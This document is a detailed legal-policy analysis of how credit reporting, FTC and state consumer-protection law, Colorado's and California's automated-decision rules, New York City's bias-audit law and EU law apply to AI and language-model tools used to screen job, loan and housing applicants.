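*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that compared only first and last names when it flagged people as possible matches to a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 people whose reports went to businesses to sue over accuracy in federal court, but not 6,332 others whose false alerts stayed in the bureau's files. An applicant suing in federal court over an invented fact would therefore need to show that the employer received it. The ruling could also affect *Kistler*, which should return to state court if the judge finds that the two women suffered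 no concrete harm. The federal limit on who can sue does not apply there.

Predictions and character labels are harder to dispute than facts. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) says that Eightfold's platform allegedly labelled applicants with terms such as "introvert". An applicant cannot disprove that label the way she could disprove a false report that she was fired. An agency must delete disputed information that it cannot verify, so she might argue that it must delete the label. The company would reply that the label is an opinion, and there seems to be no ruling on such a label from a language model. If a false fact lowered her score, she would do better to dispute that fact.

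A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. The Ninth Circuit treats information as inaccurate if it is misleading enough to affect decisions about the person. A model could cause a violation by reporting that an applicant left a job after four months but omitting that the company had closed.

An applicant has none of these rights when the employer used its own chatbot. If the chatbot made a false statement about her, she might sue the model provider for defamation. She would have a better argument than the radio host in *Walters v. OpenAI*, because a recruiter might believe the statement, whereas the journalist in that case soon found out that ChatGPT's statement was false. But she would first have to find out what the chatbot said.

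## What can deception and unfairness law reach?

Laws against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) work best against false claims about a product. A vendor that calls its résumé screener "bias-free" without good evidence can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act even if nobody proves that the software discriminated. These laws help rejected applicants much less, because they usually never saw the claim and cannot sue under Section 5. In August 2026 the FTC decided to stop treating discrimination as an unfair practice. States can still use their own consumer laws against biased tools, as Massachusetts did in a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

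### When a claim is deceptive

The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so it can lose a case because it had no evidence.

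Suppose a vendor advertises "bias-free AI screening" to employers. A reasonable employer might take this to mean that an applicant's name never changes the score, that the software passes each group at the same rate, or that it is equally accurate for every group. Under the 1983 policy, a seller is responsible for every reasonable reading of its claim, so the vendor needs evidence for all three. A model whose scores never depend on names can easily pass groups at different rates, for example because it marks down career gaps.

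The vendor's evidence may also be too weak. Suppose it tested 200 pairs of résumés differing only in the name. The model gave both résumés the same answer in 180 pairs and favored each group in 10 of the others. The measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.4 percentage points, so the test cannot rule out a gap of four points. Cutting the margin to two points would take nearly 1,000 pairs. The prompts would also have to be as detailed as those employers use, since added detail widened the gaps in Karvonen and Marks' tests.

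Materiality is the easiest element to prove here. The FTC generally presumes that express claims are material, and an employer worried about lawsuits would care whether a screener was biased.

### Cases about what AI products can do

IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software for home security systems, advertised that the software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this, and that government tests had found different error rates for different groups. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variations of them. The January 2025 order imposed no fine, but it bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, or about how well its software works for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones, without reliable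 testing.

Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted for that case as a commissioner. He wrote that the FTC was not adopting unequal error rates as the definition of bias, but that a company that leaves the word undefined must be able to support every reasonable meaning. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that calls its résumé screener unbiased without defining bias.

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was trained on academic writing, and an independent test on general text found it only about 53% accurate. The FTC's August 2025 order requires the company to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to notify customers. A vendor could mislead warehouses in the same way by selling them a résumé screener with an accuracy figure measured on software engineers' résumés.

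DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. In a case over AI security scanners, Evolv Technologies had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Cancellation could also help an employer that bought a screener because of a false claim.

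These cases have broad support. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose the FTC's newer plans for AI, call them the correct use of Section 5. Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that Section 5 does not exempt AI products.

The sums are small partly because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not use its usual court procedure to obtain refunds. The first settlement serves mainly as a warning, because a company that later breaks an FTC order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

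Deception cases could also expose tests that discrimination plaintiffs cannot get. In *Mobley*, Workday kept its bias tests secret as privileged legal work. If the FTC asks a vendor to back up a claim that its tool is fair, the vendor would have to disclose any test it relies on or find other evidence.

### When a practice is unfair

In 1994 Congress wrote a definition of unfairness into section 45(n) of title 15. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may consider public policy as evidence but may not make it the main basis for its decision.

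Applicants who lose interviews because of the résumé screener suffer a substantial injury, especially when the software affects thousands of people. They cannot reasonably avoid it because they rarely know which software an employer uses. The relevant comparison is with a screener that the vendor had tested properly, so the vendor could not justify the injury just by pointing to cheaper and faster hiring. If a $50,000 test would have prevented 5,000 wrongful rejections, it would have cost $10 for each one.

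Job applicants are much less clearly consumers than borrowers and tenants are, since they buy nothing from the vendor or the employer. The FTC has acted on behalf of people who were not a company's customers, such as those tracked with its spyware, but a vendor could still argue that applicants are not consumers.

The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the best model for a claim about careless automation. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers, including an 11-year-old girl. One suspect's entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days.

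The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions with its facial recognition system, because it had not tested the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality images and had barely trained its staff. According to the FTC, shoppers could not avoid the risk because the company did not tell them about the system. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas, but its theory of unfairness did not depend on that. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreeing to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

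In its 2022 case against Passport Automotive, a group of car dealers near Washington, DC, the FTC treated discrimination itself as the unfair practice. It alleged that Passport charged Black customers on average $291 more in interest, and Latino customers $235 more, than similar white customers. Passport settled for about $3.3 million in refunds, which also covered hidden fees, and agreed either to stop adding its own markup to loans or to charge everyone the same rate. Two of the five commissioners dissented from the unfair discrimination claim.

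### The FTC gives up discrimination claims under Section 5

On August 7, 2026, the FTC renounced the Passport theory. It said it would bring no disparate impact claims under any law and no discrimination claims of any kind under its unfairness authority. Both commissioners voted for the change.

The FTC argues mainly from the text of Section 5. But unlike civil rights statutes, Section 5 does not name the sector it covers, the traits it protects or the defences a company can raise. If "unfair" included discrimination, then in 1938 Congress would have passed the broadest civil rights law in American history, and it would have gone unrecognised for more than 80 years. Courts also expect clear wording when Congress gives an agency such wide power.

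The CFPB had made a similar argument in 2022, that discrimination could be unfair under its own consumer protection statute, which has almost identical wording. A federal judge in Texas rejected that argument in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in April 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on financial regulation.

The FTC also accuses its former majority of avoiding court rulings on unfair discrimination claims. In August 2024 it included such a claim in a case that the car dealer Coulter had agreed to settle. The next day it sued another dealer, Asbury, over very similar conduct but left that claim out. Asbury had refused to settle, so a court would have had to rule on the claim.

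The former majority had defended its position by applying the statutory test, arguing that a customer who pays more because of her race loses money, cannot avoid the loss because she doesn't know what others paid, and gets nothing in return. The FTC now says the former majority treated the disparity itself as the unlawful practice, when the agency should have to identify the policy that caused it.

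That criticism is fair for cases built only on statistics, but weaker for cases against a company that deliberately charges Black customers more, because that practice is easy to identify. The FTC has given up those claims under Section 5 too. Section 5 does not mention data security either, yet a federal appeals court allowed an unfairness case over hacked hotel records in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). But a data security case does not require a court to decide which traits the law protects. After the 2023 ruling, the FTC would probably have struggled to defend the Passport theory in court.

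The FTC also agreed to modify some of the compliance duties it had imposed on Passport, on the dealer group Napleton and on one person formerly associated with Coulter.

The FTC can still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination and companies for deception. It could sue a vendor for falsely advertising a "bias-free" screener even if it declined to sue over the bias itself. It should also still be able to bring an unfairness claim, like the one against Rite Aid, over careless use of an inaccurate tool. If a tenant-screening company's language model invented evictions, the FTC could show the injury without comparing racial groups. The August statement does not bind courts or states, and a later commission could withdraw it.

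### Could correcting a model be deceptive?

A month before it gave up discrimination claims, the FTC proposed a new use for its deception authority. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) carries out an instruction in President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws.

The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer possible. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) reports the FTC's claim that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. Ordinary errors do not count as deception, but a false claim about how often they happen could.

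Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company could avoid liability by disclosing its goal. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

Under the proposal, companies could not use obedience to a state law as a defence. The FTC's main example is Colorado's statute on automated decisions, which it thinks could push companies to change their models' output to avoid liability for discrimination. The FTC (2026) says that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law, so federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so.

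Suppose a vendor discovers that its screener gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. To comply with New Jersey's disparate impact rule, the vendor instructs the model to ignore the gaps. It does not tell employers, who thought they were paying for a ranking of the best candidates. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor may have deceived them.

This assumes that the correction made the ranking worse. The correction might have improved it if career gaps are a poor predictor of how well people do the job. The example of the two prompts for warehouse applicants showed that a fairer ranking can be just as accurate.

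The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) made a similar objection in a letter that 20 other attorneys general joined. The letter says that the FTC never explains why preventing discrimination must reduce accuracy. It adds that consumers expect products to comply with the law, so a hiring tool that screens out older people could itself be deceptive if a vendor sold it as a lawful way to screen applicants.

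The possibility of disclosure also weakens the FTC's argument about state law, because a vendor that tells employers it has corrected for career gaps can comply with New Jersey's rule without deceiving anyone. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC might still argue that state laws obstruct federal goals by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully.

Disclosure could also expose employers to claims of intentional discrimination. If a vendor announced that it had adjusted its model to reduce a racial gap, a rejected white applicant could cite the announcement as evidence against an employer that chose the tool.

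### Objections to the accuracy proposal

Groups that rarely agree criticized the proposal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that obeying state AI laws is not deceptive, and that companies are more likely to violate Section 5 by ignoring them. EPIC also points out that attempts in Congress to block state AI laws have failed, and says the FTC cannot block them with a policy statement.

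Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object to the proposal mainly on free speech grounds. They compare it to a federal agency ordering newspapers to either change their editing or print a disclaimer about their ideology. They also argue that Section 5 covers what a company says about its product and does not let the FTC judge the product's answers.

The free speech argument is strongest for a chatbot that answers political questions and weaker for software that scores loan applicants, because the score helps decide who gets a loan. The three groups themselves describe state rules on such decisions as regulating how a tool is used. Their point about accuracy does apply to hiring. A medical program's diagnosis can be checked against the patient's actual disease, but there is often no agreed right answer about who deserves an interview.

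The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favors a national AI policy and worries about excessive state regulation, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition to the administration. It knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from complying with Section 5. State consumer laws have operated alongside the FTC Act for decades, and the only case the FTC cites on preemption concerned natural gas companies. ICLE also notes that the major AI providers warn users about errors, which makes it hard to argue that they promised perfect accuracy.

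That last argument does not fully answer the FTC, which objects to secret goals rather than mistakes. A warning that a model may be wrong does not tell customers that someone has deliberately changed its answers. But ICLE is right that the FTC would have to start from what a particular company told its customers. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the exception was an ordinary case about exaggerated advertising.

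Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite the precedent of a Federal Communications Commission order against Comcast, which tried to enforce a 2005 policy statement on internet access. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements do not give an agency regulatory power. A vendor might still hesitate to correct a biased model if it feared an expensive FTC investigation.

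The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In its August statement on discrimination, the FTC expressly said it was not displacing state law.

### How states use the same kind of law

Massachusetts has pursued a kind of case that the FTC will no longer pursue. In July 2025 its attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, over the company's automated loan decisions. The state alleged that one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, failed to test its models for unequal effects, and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal.

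Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, adopt written policies on its use of AI, test its models for unfair results and report to the attorney general. The allegations concerned conventional scoring models, but a language model could produce a similar result without being given a default rate. Its input includes the name of the applicant's college, and it may have learned in training to favor or disfavor that college.

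The state's approach avoids some difficulties that the *Mobley* plaintiffs face. An attorney general can demand a lender's data before suing, and if the claim is that the lender failed to test its models, the lender's own records will show its procedures. A state that relies on its own discrimination law, rather than the federal credit statute, also avoids a dispute over the CFPB's 2026 rule. But the state's case settled, so no court decided whether a failure to test is unfair in itself.

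In 2024, Texas used its consumer law against Pieces Technologies, whose product summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. A language model does a similar task when it summarises a loan file or a rental application. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the Texas attorney general concluded this figure was probably inaccurate.

A claim like that needs a very large test. If reviewers check summaries at random and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number they checked. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. A vendor that had checked 1,000 and found no severe errors could claim only that the rate was probably below 0.3%.

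Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any error rate it publishes, or have an independent auditor verify the figure. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Employers and landlords would benefit from the same information about screening software, but these terms would not require a vendor to publish an error rate.

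Few cases so far apply consumer law to automated refusals. In July 2026, the attorneys general told the FTC that lenders and landlords are responsible for their algorithms. They cited Earnest for lenders and a federal settlement with Willow Bridge for landlords. The Willow Bridge settlement concerned information sharing and coordinated rents, and would not help a tenant whom a model had rejected.

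### What the rejected person can recover

Many state statutes against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) protect people who buy goods or services. A borrower or tenant may be able to sue under one because she is seeking a loan or a home, but a job applicant usually has a weaker claim. Some of these statutes also exempt businesses that another agency regulates, which can include lenders.

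A rejected applicant may also struggle to connect her loss to the false statement. When a vendor tells an employer that its screener is "bias-free", the employer relies on that statement, but the applicant never sees it. She would have a better deception claim if the job page had promised that a person would read every application when software rejected most of them. Even then, she would have to show that the promise harmed her, which would be hard if she would have applied anyway.

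A successful government case may not help her either. An order can stop a vendor from making a claim, and a settlement can send money to its customers or the state, but neither will usually make the employer reconsider her application. Deception law also does little about a vendor that makes no promises. General phrases such as "responsible AI" are often too vague to be deceptive, and silence about bias is deceptive only if it leaves a misleading impression. A careful vendor that publishes a slightly exaggerated accuracy figure could therefore face a stronger deception case than one that never tested its screener and never claimed it was fair.

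## What do newer laws on automated decisions add?

Newer laws mostly give applicants information. Colorado will require employers, lenders and landlords to tell applicants when software influenced a refusal, California makes employers keep the data, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools. European courts already require companies to explain some automated decisions. These laws could help rejected applicants overcome problems that defeat claims under older statutes, but the American ones are weakly enforced or do not cover language models that only summarise. Colorado's law, the broadest of them, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a court order prevents the state from enforcing it at first.

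### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on discrimination by AI, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, the new act drops the duty of care and the mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

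The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers hiring, housing, lending and several other areas. If the warehouse employer uses a model to reject an applicant in February 2027, it must have told her beforehand that it uses such a tool, for example through a prominent notice on the job page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. It must also tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, as well as the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

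She can then correct factual errors in that data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must look at the primary evidence and may not default to the software's output. If a tenth of the 736 people who failed in the warehouse example asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the employer would need about 12 hours of staff time, which it would have trouble calling commercially unreasonable.

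The statute does not clearly entitle her to reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would add that right. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically, disclose any score it relied on and identify the data behind any inference. A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would break the rule. The CFPB took much the same position for lenders in 2022 but later withdrew it. Colorado would extend that position to hiring and housing. An employer could not meet this standard by copying a language model's explanation without checking it.

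Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns employers that the draft rules go well beyond the statute. The attorney general can reply that the legislature told him to clarify the required disclosures so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. That is a reasonable basis for requiring an explanation of why a decision was made, but a court might disagree.

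The act is less helpful to an applicant who wants to prove disparate impact. Deployers must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act. It does not clearly require them to keep pass rates by race or age.

### Dividing liability between vendor and deployer

Colorado's act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws when software materially influences a decision. This should make it easier to sue a vendor in Colorado than under the agent theory in *Mobley*. But because the act creates no new right to sue, a vendor could still argue that it is liable only if the older discrimination statute already covers it.

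Courts must divide fault between the companies. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault. The vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $30,000 unless other Colorado law makes each company liable for the whole sum. The act also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other company, which would affect indemnities like those Workday negotiates. This ban does not protect a deployer that received the required documentation from the developer but used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

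Model providers will often fall outside the act, because a company is not a developer if someone built its component into a decision tool without the company's actual knowledge. The August draft would require vendors to collect documentation from the language model's provider and pass it on, but a provider that never marketed its model for such decisions may not have any.

General chatbots have their own exemption, which applies if nobody intends the chatbot to be used in such decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies permit some of these uses under conditions, so the exemption may not cover their chatbots. If a provider banned these uses outright, an employer that ignored the ban might still claim the exemption. The better reading is that the exemption would not apply, because the employer itself intended the use.

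### The suit against Colorado

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general over the 2024 act. It alleged, among other things, that the act violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. The federal government joined the suit on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act unlawfully made companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

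Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the order covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes the 2026 act. The attorney general may not investigate or sue over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the docket showed no request by mid-November.

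If the state adopts its rules in late December, xAI could file in late January and wait months for a ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties, so nobody could enforce them during that time. He also could not later punish violations from that period.

The replacement act removed most of what the Justice Department objected to, including the duty to prevent disparities and the exemption for diversity. xAI can amend its complaint, and a dispute over compelled disclosure might survive, but the new act leaves little basis for the equal protection claim.

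Even without the suit, enforcement would be modest. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

### California's records and bias tests

California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They interpret the state's existing employment discrimination law, so a rejected applicant can use them in her own lawsuit. They cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, whether or not it uses a language model.

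Their record-keeping rule fills the largest gap in proving disparate impact. Employers must keep these systems' inputs and outputs for at least four years, while federal rules require them to keep hiring records for one. This should include prompts, résumé text and scores. The rule also covers data used to customise a system for a particular employer. It does not require the vendor to keep an old model available for experts to rerun.

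The regulations let a court deciding a discrimination claim consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, what the results were and what the employer did about them. They do not require employers to test.

Unlike federal law, this gives an employer a reason to test. An employer that wants credit for its testing will probably have to show the court the results, whereas Workday could keep its tests privileged because it had not relied on them. The regulations do not require employers to give applicants notice or reasons, so someone who never learns that software scored her may not know there is data to ask for.

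### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could pass that comparison and still reject one group much more often, because groups with similar shares above the median can have very different shares in the top 5%. The city's rules also allow auditors to pool data from several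 employers, which can produce or hide a disparity, as with Employers X and Y.

An employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have helped the age-discrimination collective in *Mobley*.

Few employers appear to comply with New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. A tool is covered only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion, and an employer can easily say that its recruiters treat scores as one consideration among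 many.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline did not reach the right department. A system that depends on complaints works badly when candidates cannot see the tool, whether or not the tool uses a language model.

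### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires or that the person explicitly consents to, but even then people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

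The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted both rights in cases about credit scoring. In the first, decided in December 2023, a lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Judge Lin raised a similar concern when she asked Workday's lawyer who would be liable for a secretly biased tool.

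In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. It might be enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

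A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds another right. Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. The listed high-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, but not ordinary private tenant screening.

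Article 86 was due to apply on August 2, 2026. In May the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk hiring and credit systems until December 2, 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies and regulates these systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. An applicant could therefore argue that she already has the right in Article 86. A deployer would answer that no hiring tool counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

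### Could a language model's deployer explain itself?

A deployer could not safely rely on the model's own explanation of a decision. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and experiments show that models' explanations often omit factors that changed their answers. Telling an applicant that a language model compared her résumé with the job description would probably be too general, because she would not learn what was done with her data.

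The court's suggestion about changed data is easier to follow. A lender could remove facts from the file and rerun the model, as it might to find the principal reasons under Regulation B. If the model mostly stops refusing her once the lender removes her overdrafts, the lender can tell her that the model would probably have approved her without them.

A person can ask for an explanation months after the decision, when the provider may have already retired the model. The deployer would therefore have to run any tests the explanation requires when it makes the decision, or keep access to the old version. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor whose score largely determines the decision may itself owe the explanation, and would then need the same access from the provider.

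An explanation could show an applicant that a career gap lowered her score, but not whether the model rejects more women than men, which is the question in a discrimination case.

### How much must the software decide?

Whether these laws apply depends on how much the software contributes to a decision, and they set different thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's act with a second set of California rules, which the state issued under its privacy law and which also take effect on January 1, 2027. The California rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when the software replaces human judgment. They require a notice and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person, with an exception for some hiring tools that work without unlawful discrimination.

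Suppose a model ranks 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter opens only the top 100 applications. At another company, a model writes a neutral summary of each application, with no score or recommendation, and a recruiter decides after reading it. The laws would probably apply as follows.

| Law | Ranking, with the top 100 read | Summaries, with a recruiter deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | Yes | No |
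| California's employment regulations | Yes | Probably |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, for the 900 nobody read | No, if the recruiter also checks other information |
| New York City's audit law | Probably, since the ranking alone excludes 900 people | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, for the 900 nobody read | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, once it applies | Possibly |

The ranking case is fairly easy because no person considered 900 of the applicants. Summaries are a common use of language models, and these laws cover them least. Under Colorado's act, an applicant who lost a job because a summary omitted a qualification might never learn that a model wrote the summary. Colorado's exemption ends if the summary includes an inference that materially influences the decision, so the act could apply to a summary with a phrase such as "limited leadership experience".

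### Cost, overlap and race

Businesses object to the cost of the draft rules that Colorado issued on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) points out that the state has not estimated what compliance would cost and asks for at least 12 months after the rules are final. The request for more time is reasonable because companies may see the final rules only weeks before they take effect.

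Crenshaw also opposes presuming that software materially influenced a decision whenever a person reviewed its output and reached the same result. He argues that a good recruiter and a good model will often agree, so agreement does not prove influence. That is true, but the employer holds the evidence, and people in the résumé experiment followed even severely biased recommendations. An employer can also rebut the presumption with records of an independent review, which it could create by recording the recruiter's view before she sees the score.

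He is less persuasive when he says that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, because the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the output. His worry that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates is more serious, particularly for fraud detection, but lenders and credit bureaus have disclosed credit scores for years and still use them. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

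A second objection, that new laws only add paperwork because discrimination is already illegal, is partly right. Colorado lets a lender's federal refusal notice satisfy its act if the notice includes the additional information the act requires. But the older laws do not require employers to tell job applicants that software scored them, and most of the difficulties in *Mobley* concern access to data, so four years of saved scores would help an applicant more than another ban on discrimination.

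In its complaint against Colorado, the Justice Department objected that deployers who face liability for racial disparities will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." The same argument applies to New York City, where an employer must publish its impact ratios by race. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 will want a higher one next year, and if it rewrites its prompt to raise the ratio, a rejected applicant may sue under *Ricci*.

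One reply is that measuring a disparity does not commit an employer to a particular response. The employer can correct a model without adjusting anyone's score by race, and it needs the figures to find out whether it is violating Title VII. The objection still has some force against laws that make unequal results public or penalise them. It has very little force against Colorado's current act, because telling an applicant why an employer rejected her does not push the employer towards any racial balance.

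### Executive Order 14365 and Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming it might force models to produce false results. The federal government's intervention in xAI's case was its first attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order, according to the National Law Review.

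The order cannot repeal a state law. It depends on courts, funding conditions and agencies such as the FTC. The FTC's theory that its own statute displaces some state laws is still a proposal, and when the agency published it in July, the main example was a Colorado act that the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Congress could override state laws directly, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 congressional leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. The White House sent Congress new recommendations for overriding state AI laws in March 2026.

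A federal law preempting state and local AI regulation would most obviously threaten Colorado's act and New York City's audit requirement, which single out automated tools. California's employment regulations and New Jersey's disparate impact rule would be harder to displace because they interpret discrimination statutes that also govern decisions made by people. Much would depend on whether Congress exempted generally applicable laws.
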